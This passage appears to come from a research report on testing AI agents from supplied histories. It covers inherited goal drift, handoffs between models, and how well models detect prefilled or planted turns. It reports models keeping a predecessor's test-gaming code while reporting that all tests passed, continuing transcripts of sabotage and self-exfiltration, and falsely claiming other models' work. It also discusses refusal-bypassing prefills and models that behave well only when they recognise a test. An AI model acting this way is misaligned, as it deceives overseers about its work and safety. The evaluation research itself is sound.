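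The format of a supplied history can also change later behaviour. When Sinha and colleagues removed the written-out reasoning steps from earlier turns, models that needed a prompt to make them reason stopped reasoning, apparently because they copied the format of the earlier answers. Qwen3's reasoning models kept reasoning because their training had prepared them for such histories. Outside testers often have to supply histories without reasoning, so some agents could behave less carefully in these tests than in a real run.

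### Taking over a fund that had drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) let an agent manage a simulated investment fund. The agent is instructed in its system prompt to maximise profit and ignore emissions, but it also receives emails and news reports pressing it to invest in greener companies. Goal drift means moving away from the goal in the system prompt. If the fund is fully invested, the drift score is the share of its money in stocks that serve the other goal.

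GPT-4o-mini drifted under the pressure, while the newer models stayed at almost zero drift for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted.

In another test, the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. The newer model took control ten steps after the switch was due. In the last test, each model built its own history by pursuing profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited its system prompt to demand low emissions instead.

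| Model | Recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift? | Recovered after the 32-step phase? | Followed the edited prompt after its own history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Partly | Not reliably | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Partly | Not reliably | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not reliably | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Usually not fully | Not reliably | No |
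| Qwen3-235B | No | Not reliably | No |

So a model that doesn't drift on its own can still continue the drift in a history it didn't write. The last column also shows a risk of testing from saved checkpoints. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning wrote those histories themselves under a different prompt, and they kept pursuing the old goal. For the same reason, if the company added a warning to the invoice agent's prompt and tested it from an old checkpoint, the warning could look useless.

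But the drift score mixes changes of goal with failures to sell inherited stocks. When a newer model takes over, the fund still holds the green stocks that GPT-4o-mini bought. After the 32-step phase, many models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt tells the agent to reallocate the entire budget, but the agent could equally have kept its goal and failed to sell the old stocks. When the researchers left that instruction out of the prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's drift.

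All the continuations in the first column also share a single GPT-4o-mini run, so another drifted run might have produced a different ranking. The result also depended on the environment, since only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after the equivalent takeover in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt there told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, so treating the sickest first counted as drift. The score measures obedience to the prompt, which in this case differs from safety.

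### Current models and inherited cheating

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on much newer models. In 30 of its tasks, a weaker model has already cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. The tested model takes over the session and has to check the work, repair it and tell the team.

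Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Pass rates on the takeovers ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon. Part of the difference comes from the extra work, since a model that starts from scratch has nothing to repair or report.

Most failures were in coding. The flagship models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. Often the model pointed out the problem but left it in place. In one task, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one particular input, to make the code pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

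In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. The new model then left an edited test file in place in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but left code written for one special input in 16 of 24, down from 22. Most of the models' failures were failures to undo an earlier cheat, not choices to cheat. If the supplied history already contains a harmful action, an attack tester should likewise count only the harm that the tested agent adds.

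### Histories that are too good

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified by having a strong model continue a weaker model's work, and vice versa. They switched models at seven step counts. Between 5% and 50% of the first model's runs on similarly difficult tasks had ended by these points. The table gives average success rates on the tasks that were unfinished at the switch. The last column shows the results when the second model received the first model's code edits but not its conversation.

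| Model that finishes the task | Alone | With the other model's full history | With only its file edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, after Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after Luna | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, after Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after Sol | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The strong models scored 10 and 16 percentage points lower when given a weak model's history, while the weak models scored 11 and 17 points higher when given a strong model's history. If a tester gives a small agent a history written by the best model available, the agent may appear far more competent than it is, as it would with the tidy starting states described earlier.

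For GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the conversation while keeping Luna's code edits recovered about three-quarters of the loss, so the conversation caused most of it. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same change recovered only a third, so Haiku's code edits probably caused much of the loss.

*AgentBaton* (2026) replayed recorded actions to restore workspaces at 30% and 75% of a run. It found that the best way to pass on the history depends on which model hands over to which. It suggests that hidden reasoning may matter, because GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning isn't available to the model that takes over.

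None of these experiments included a prompt injection. An agent whose history contains careless work could plausibly also read a supplier's document carelessly, but nobody has shown that the effect carries over or how large it would be.

### A clean history over an uncorrected environment

In the running-total task, a history without mistakes helped the model, since nothing outside the conversation contradicted it. An agent also has files and databases, which may still contain an error that is missing from the history.

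*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) changed the history and the environment separately. The experiment started from 319 saved states in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each state with four versions of the history, while the wrong value stayed in the environment. The table gives the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the agent got right.

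| History given to the agent | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the right value | 44% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note that identifies the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |

The rewritten history contained the right value, yet the agents did worse than with the original. They may have skipped the entry that the history marked as done, but most of the loss was on other entries, which Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain. The gain from the helpful note is less surprising, because the note included an answer and showed that work remained. Many continuations used all 24 of their steps, which may have affected the size of both differences.

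In a second experiment, the researchers stopped agents just after they had changed a database in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They either kept or undid the change, and either kept the success message or replaced it with an error message. When the change was undone, agents completed 28% of tasks after the success message and 45% after the error message. When the change was kept, they completed 49% after the success message and 38% after the error message. The error message stated outright that no data had changed, so the wording may explain some of the effect.

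The 17-point gap when the change was missing gives a rough idea of the harm from a prefilled history that mentions a spreadsheet nobody has created. A tester who corrects a recorded history should therefore make the same corrections in the environment, or leave the mistake visible in both.

### One conditional rate, three overall rates

A supplied history lets the tester measure what an agent does in a particular state, *q(s)* in the earlier notation, but not how often the agent reaches that state, *d(s)*.

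Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester gives the invoice agent a history in which it has already approved two invoices without checking them. From there the hidden paragraph works 40% of the time, while from all other states it works 1% of the time. If a share *r* of the agent's own runs reach the careless state, the overall success rate is

*r* · 40% + (1 − *r*) · 1%

| Share of runs that reach the careless state | Success rate from that state | Overall success rate |
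|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 1.0% |

The mid-trajectory test gives 40% in all three cases. With the first agent, nearly every successful attack goes through the careless state, so the company should fix the carelessness. With the last agent, about 4% of successful attacks go through that state, so fixing it would barely change the overall rate.

To estimate *r*, the tester can run the agent to step 150 without any attack and count how often it skips the checks. If it never skips them in 60 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that *r* is below about 5%, and that the careless state adds no more than two percentage points to the overall rate. Those runs take 9,000 steps, but they don't depend on the wording of the attack, so the tester can reuse the count for every wording and save the endpoints as on-policy prefixes.

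Menon and colleagues ran each newer model ten times without inherited drift. Ten runs in which a model never drifts are compatible with a drift rate of up to about 26%, so they can't establish that Qwen3-235B would rarely drift on its own.

The frequency of such mismatches can also vary greatly between environments. In the planning benchmark used by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents declared 1,074 episodes finished, and in 393 of them (37%) the environment held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered. In AppWorld, all 72 database changes reported as successful had taken effect, so the researchers had to create the mismatch themselves.

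Histories from another model also occur in real use. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex let users change models mid-task, and some systems switch to a cheaper model automatically. If a company's agent switches models, sessions begun by the weaker model belong in its tests, in proportion to how often the switch happens. An attacker may also push the agent towards a bad state, for example by sending several harmless emails that get it used to skipping checks. The count from ordinary runs would then underestimate how often the agent reaches that state under attack.

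## Prefill awareness: models that notice the history is not theirs

A model that continues somebody else's work may notice that it didn't write the earlier turns. If it then behaves differently than it would with its own history, the test result will be misleading. In the worst case, a model with a harmful plan would behave well whenever it recognised a planted history and carry out the plan in real use.

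*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of prefill awareness, a model's ability to notice inserted or edited turns. Detection means the model correctly reports, when asked, that a turn was inserted. Resistance means its continuation moves away from the inserted text and back towards its usual behaviour, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

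### Tea or coffee

If a tester inserts "I want to take over the world" into a model's reply and the model refuses to continue, it may have recognised that it didn't write the sentence, or it may refuse to continue any text of that kind. Inserted political opinions create a similar ambiguity, because a model can infer from its general character that it wouldn't hold the stated view.

Wang and colleagues therefore used questions with nothing at stake, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote the questions and seven rewordings of each, and 1,527 questions remained after duplicates were removed. A question counted for a given model only if the model chose the same option for all seven rewordings, which established its usual answer. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. If it abandons an inserted preference for blockbusters, safety training is unlikely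 to be the reason.

The researchers tampered with the model's side of the conversation in three ways:

- In tampered reasoning, the model receives the start of a chain of thought, cut off mid-sentence, and has to continue it. Outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so for these models the researchers put a visible block marked as thinking into the reply.
- In a tampered answer, the reply already begins with about 25 words in favour of one option.
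- In a tampered earlier turn, the history contains a complete answer that the model never gave, and the user then asks for one final choice.

The inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual choice. After the model replied, the researchers asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

### Detecting without resisting, and the reverse

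Eight models accepted prefilled text and had enough stable preferences for the test. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, and it never disowned text it had written. The table gives its results for these insertions.

| What the researchers tampered with | Detected | Detected, but kept the inserted choice | Not detected, but returned to its usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
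| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. When Opus 4.5 resisted a tampered earlier turn, it usually did so without identifying the insertion, so a tester who only asked the model whether it wrote the turn would miss most of this resistance. Tampered earlier turns are the most relevant case for agent testing because testers can still supply them to models that no longer accept a prefilled partial reply.

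Detection rates also depend on how the question is worded and whether the model can reason before answering. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, it detected 95% of tampered reasoning, and its balanced accuracy on tampered earlier turns rose from near chance to about 70%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of inserted texts that the model flags and the share of genuine texts that it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. A question that didn't mention insertion produced lower accuracy than the standard one.

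The 95% may be due in large part to the visible thinking block. In 97% of the cases where Opus 4.5 detected tampered reasoning, it cited an odd structure, mainly the block itself, which it rarely writes for casual questions. A real hidden chain of thought would not have this feature. But the untampered replies the paper prints for this condition also contain a thinking block, and the model seldom flagged untampered replies. So the block may not be the whole cause, even though the model cites it.

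*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models detected edits to their own reasoning with only very modest accuracy. They detected edits to another model's reasoning about as well, which suggests that they were noticing something odd in the text rather than a departure from their own thinking.

### Style and direction

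In the standard test, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, after being told to argue for a given option. To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models reword this text while keeping its arguments. The table shows how the odds of detection or resistance changed. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

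| Tested model | Odds of detection when another model reworded the text | Odds of detection when the text opposed the preference | Odds of resistance when the text opposed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | × 4.7 | × 1.7 | × 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | × 5.7 | × 1.8 | × 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 23 | × 1.7 (not significant) | × 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | × 1.0 | × 3.7 | × 14 |

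For the Claude models, style mattered most for detection. As a rough guide, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises a 35% detection rate to about 70%. A tester who takes a history from another company's model should therefore expect higher detection rates than the 9–35%. In all eight models, resistance depended mainly on direction, and rewording had small, inconsistent effects.

The other four models almost never detected ordinary tampering, but some reacted to extreme changes in style. When the researchers rewrote the inserted text in cutesy internet baby talk, Gemma 3 27B flagged it 96% of the time, compared with 1% for text in capital letters. DeepSeek V3 flagged the baby talk only 7.5% of the time. Such extreme styles may also draw a model into role-play, so these rates aren't comparable with the main results.

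Imitating the tested model's style makes inserted text harder to detect. When the writer of the inserted text first saw five of the tested model's real answers, Opus 4.5's three detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate for tampered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

The researchers also ran a high-stakes version with 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. Opus 4.5's resistance to tampered reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or described the inserted view as its own mistake. In one case, the researchers inserted an earlier turn arguing that it is wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 corrected this and called its first response absurdly overthought. A model can therefore usually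 reject a bad history and still treat it as its own.

### Continuing a misaligned history

A misalignment-continuation test gives an agent a history in which it has already begun to do something seriously wrong, and checks whether it carries on. Wang and colleagues used 500 transcripts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and screened for realism by Claude Sonnet 4. In these transcripts, agents sabotage research, access data without permission or copy an AI model to an outside location. The researchers cut each transcript in its last quarter, just before a message that showed misaligned behaviour, and had the tested model write the next response.

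GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misaligned behaviour in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Models acknowledged the earlier wrongdoing far less often. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, and most models in fewer than 10%.

The researchers then asked each model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. But the test had no control transcripts that the model had written itself, because it is hard to get a model to produce such egregious behaviour on its own. Nobody knows how often Opus 4.5 would deny harmful actions it had really taken. If it also denied 88% of those, its answers would contain no information about authorship.

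The 88% is nearly ten times the detection rate for tampered earlier turns in the preference test, and several differences could explain the gap. The transcripts contain far more text the model didn't write, they come from another company's model, and the actions in them are extreme. Extreme content alone does not seem enough to explain the gap, since Opus 4.5 detected tampering poorly in the high-stakes version of the preference test. But that comparison is inconclusive because a short answer about morality is very different from a long record of sabotage.

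### Coding runs, success and hidden tags

The tested models can write their own transcripts for harmless tasks, which makes a proper control possible. Wang and colleagues had six models work through 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench, as well as simulated office tasks and chats generated with Petri. They asked each model about its own transcripts and the others', leaving out comparisons between Claude models. The table gives balanced accuracy on the coding runs for four wordings of the question.

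| Tested model | Standard question | No mention of insertion | Invited to reason | Told how insertion works and what to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 51% | 49% | 48% |

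When asked a different question, Opus 4.5 drops from the best of the six models to near chance, while Opus 4.6 improves. Results also depend on the type of task. On chats, Opus 4.5 scored between 50% and 55% with every wording, while GPT-5.2 reached 74% with the standard question. These results would be unlikely if the models had a stable ability to recognise their own work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to answer "me", claiming the work as their own, when the code had passed its tests. Gemini claimed a run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended in a successful fix, adding "I remember the whole thinking process." In the invoice test, a model with this tendency might accept a stronger agent's competent history and reject its own clumsy one.

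Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite tendency. In the comparison of successful and failed runs, it answered "not me" almost regardless of the author, and denied writing most of its own successful runs. It would have seemed nearly perfect on a test that measured only how often it flagged histories it hadn't written. The tendency can't have held for every wording of the question, because a balanced accuracy of 86% requires the model to accept at least 72% of its own transcripts.

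A bug in the test software provided another clue. When Inspect reloaded saved transcripts, it could add tags containing an encoded message identifier to the ends of GPT-5.2's turns. Inspect's viewer didn't show the tags, but the tested model received them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the turns, and in one case remarked that it wouldn't insert hidden tracking data into its replies.

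On chats, Opus 4.5's attribution rate, apparently the share of transcripts it disowned, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding runs, the rate was 8.5 percentage points lower with the tags, but that is only four of 47 transcripts. The same kind of fault could affect any test that resumes from a saved transcript. Even an on-policy prefix may look foreign to the model after being saved and reloaded.

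*Style, Not Self* (2026) found a similarly superficial cue, solution length, when models had to pick their own code from a pair of solutions. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Models that write long solutions appeared to recognise their own code, while those that write short ones scored well below chance.

Models may also detect a history that is not theirs by checking it against their internal activity. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models can compare the text in their reply with their internal activity from just before it, which partly reflects what they intended to write. A model keeps no memory between calls, so it would have to recompute that activity when it reads the history. An exact copy of its own history should pass this check, but a history from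 another source might not.

### Models hardly ever raise the matter unprompted

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 2,772 items, built from 198 public conversations. In each item, one assistant turn was either the original or a replacement, usually from another model. The models rated how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, which means it would give a replaced turn a higher rating than an original one 80% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

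This experiment measures whether a model notices a break within a conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing, since the tested models hadn't written the original turns either. For a given tested model, replacements were also about equally hard to detect whichever model had supplied them.

The researchers then asked each model to continue the conversation. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, and the models continued altered and original conversations at nearly the same rate. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering unprompted. In one item, the researchers had inserted a passage about a programming tool into a conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 was certain, when asked, that somebody had inserted the passage, but when told to continue, it ignored the passage and carried on with the conversation.

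This is reassuring for testers who use supplied histories in ordinary tasks, but it doesn't rule out an effect on behaviour. In the preference test, Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual choice without identifying the insertion. The experiment also changed only one turn per conversation, whereas a supplied agent history may consist almost entirely of another model's actions. A model that deliberately behaved well in tests would also have no reason to say that it had recognised one.

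### Open-weight models and forced openings

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied prefills attackers use to get past a model's refusals. They gave ten open-weight models 1,085 harmful requests and forced each reply to begin as if the model had agreed. Afterwards they asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

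When the forced opening had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the replies as intended. Some models also disown their ordinary replies, so the models did not necessarily recognise the other 74.7% as tampered. The table shows how often five of the models claimed their replies across all the requests.

| Model | Claimed its ordinary reply | Claimed its reply with a forced opening | Difference in points |
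|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.9% | 11.2% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 28.6% | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.4% | 86.3% | 0.1 |

Qwen3-4B disowned most of its forced replies, but it disowned its normal replies at nearly the same rate. Qwen3-14B had the largest difference between the two rates, although a larger model from the same family had almost none.

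The answers also depended on how the question was framed. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, with or without a forced opening. Their apparent recognition of forced openings also disappeared when the opening was a harmless sentence unrelated to the request. These models seem to have disowned replies because the content was harmful, not because they noticed the insertion. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to use harmless questions. But the two larger Gemma models still distinguished harmless forced openings from their ordinary replies.

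An experiment on the models' internals supports the same explanation. Earlier research found a direction in a model's internal activity that is closely linked to refusing harmful requests. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this direction from six models, the difference between ordinary and forced replies nearly disappeared in all six. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in several models, so the refusal mechanism probably isn't the only cause.

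After training on the first question, every model from 8 to 32 billion parameters got better at distinguishing ordinary from forced replies. The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering, and on most models the forced openings then succeeded more often, by up to 28.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate filter on a model's outputs instead of relying on its self-reports. The models they tested are smaller than current frontier systems, which may be better at noticing an attack.

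### Recovery or recognition

A model that responds safely to a misaligned history may have stopped because it believed it had started something wrong. Developers want to measure this recovery, because a model that drifts into bad behaviour in real use should correct itself. But the model may instead have recognised that the history was planted, or realised for some other reason that it was being tested. In that case, its response is weak evidence of what it would do after a bad decision of its own.

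Let *r* be the share of histories that the model recognises as planted, *a* its rate of safe responses to those, and *b* its rate when it takes the history for its own. The test measures

P(safe) = *r* · *a* + (1 − *r*) · *b*

but the tester wants to know *b*. Suppose a model recognises 88% of the histories and responds safely to 94% of them all. If recognition makes no difference, *b* is 94%. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a planted history, then 94% = 88% + 12% · *b*, and *b* is only 50%. The same test result is compatible with a model that nearly always recovers and one that recovers half the time.

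The tester could use only the histories the model identifies as its own. Out of 500 transcripts, that would leave about 60, enough for a rough estimate. But the researchers asked about authorship after the model had continued the transcript, so the continuation may have influenced the answer. A model that has just refused to continue, for example, may be more likely to answer that it didn't write the earlier messages.

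The preference test provides some evidence for recovery. Rewording by another model made the Claude models much more likely to detect an insertion, but hardly changed how often they resisted it. If recognition were the main cause of resistance, resistance should have risen with detection. Opus 4.5 also resisted most strongly in the high-stakes version, where it was bad at detection.

But models can use the knowledge when someone prompts them to. Wang and colleagues added a system prompt that warned Opus 4.5 about inserted text and told it not to let such text steer it. Detection rose by 24–28 percentage points and resistance by 17–45. The instruction not to be steered probably accounts for part of the increase in resistance. The warning also made the model more suspicious of its own writing. When no one had tampered with its earlier turns, it departed from its previous answer in 12% of cases,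 up from 1%.

To pass continuation tests consistently while remaining dangerous, a misaligned model would have to reliably recognise planted histories, object to them, and never object to its own misconduct. This looks difficult for the models tested so far, because their results change with the wording of a question or the presence of a tag. It may not stay difficult, and a model that can do this only some of the time is enough to distort a success rate.

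### Controls for an attack test

The best control for prefill awareness is a prefix that the tested model wrote itself. Such prefixes are easy to get for the invoice agent, because its first 150 steps are ordinary work and the attack arrives in someone else's document, so the tester doesn't have to write any of the agent's actions. Prefill awareness is a bigger problem for tests that begin after the agent has obeyed the attacker, since a resistant agent may never reach that state on its own.

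A tester who has to use supplied histories should also run histories the model wrote itself for the same task through the same software. Both sets need the same tool-call format and the same treatment of old reasoning. The tester should also compare the raw requests to the model, where Inspect's hidden tags were visible. Even if the formatting matches, a difference in the attack's success rate could come from the content of the histories, such as careless earlier work.

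The tester can then ask about authorship in a separate branch from each prefix, before the attack arrives. This keeps the question out of the attack run and prevents the agent's reaction to the attack from influencing its answer. Suppose the agent denies writing 60% of the supplied histories. If it also denies writing 55% of its own, it can barely tell them apart, but a rate of 5% for its own would be a serious warning that it can. The tester needs to try several wordings, because the results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 changed so much with the question.

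Testers should report detection and resistance separately, each alongside its rate on self-written histories. Style matching may bring detection close to zero, as the five sample answers did for Opus 4.5, while the agent still departs from decisions it wouldn't have made. For a misaligned history with no self-written counterpart, the tester can present the same actions in several styles. If detection varies across the styles but the rate of safe responses stays the same, recognition is a less likely explanation for the agent's good behaviour.
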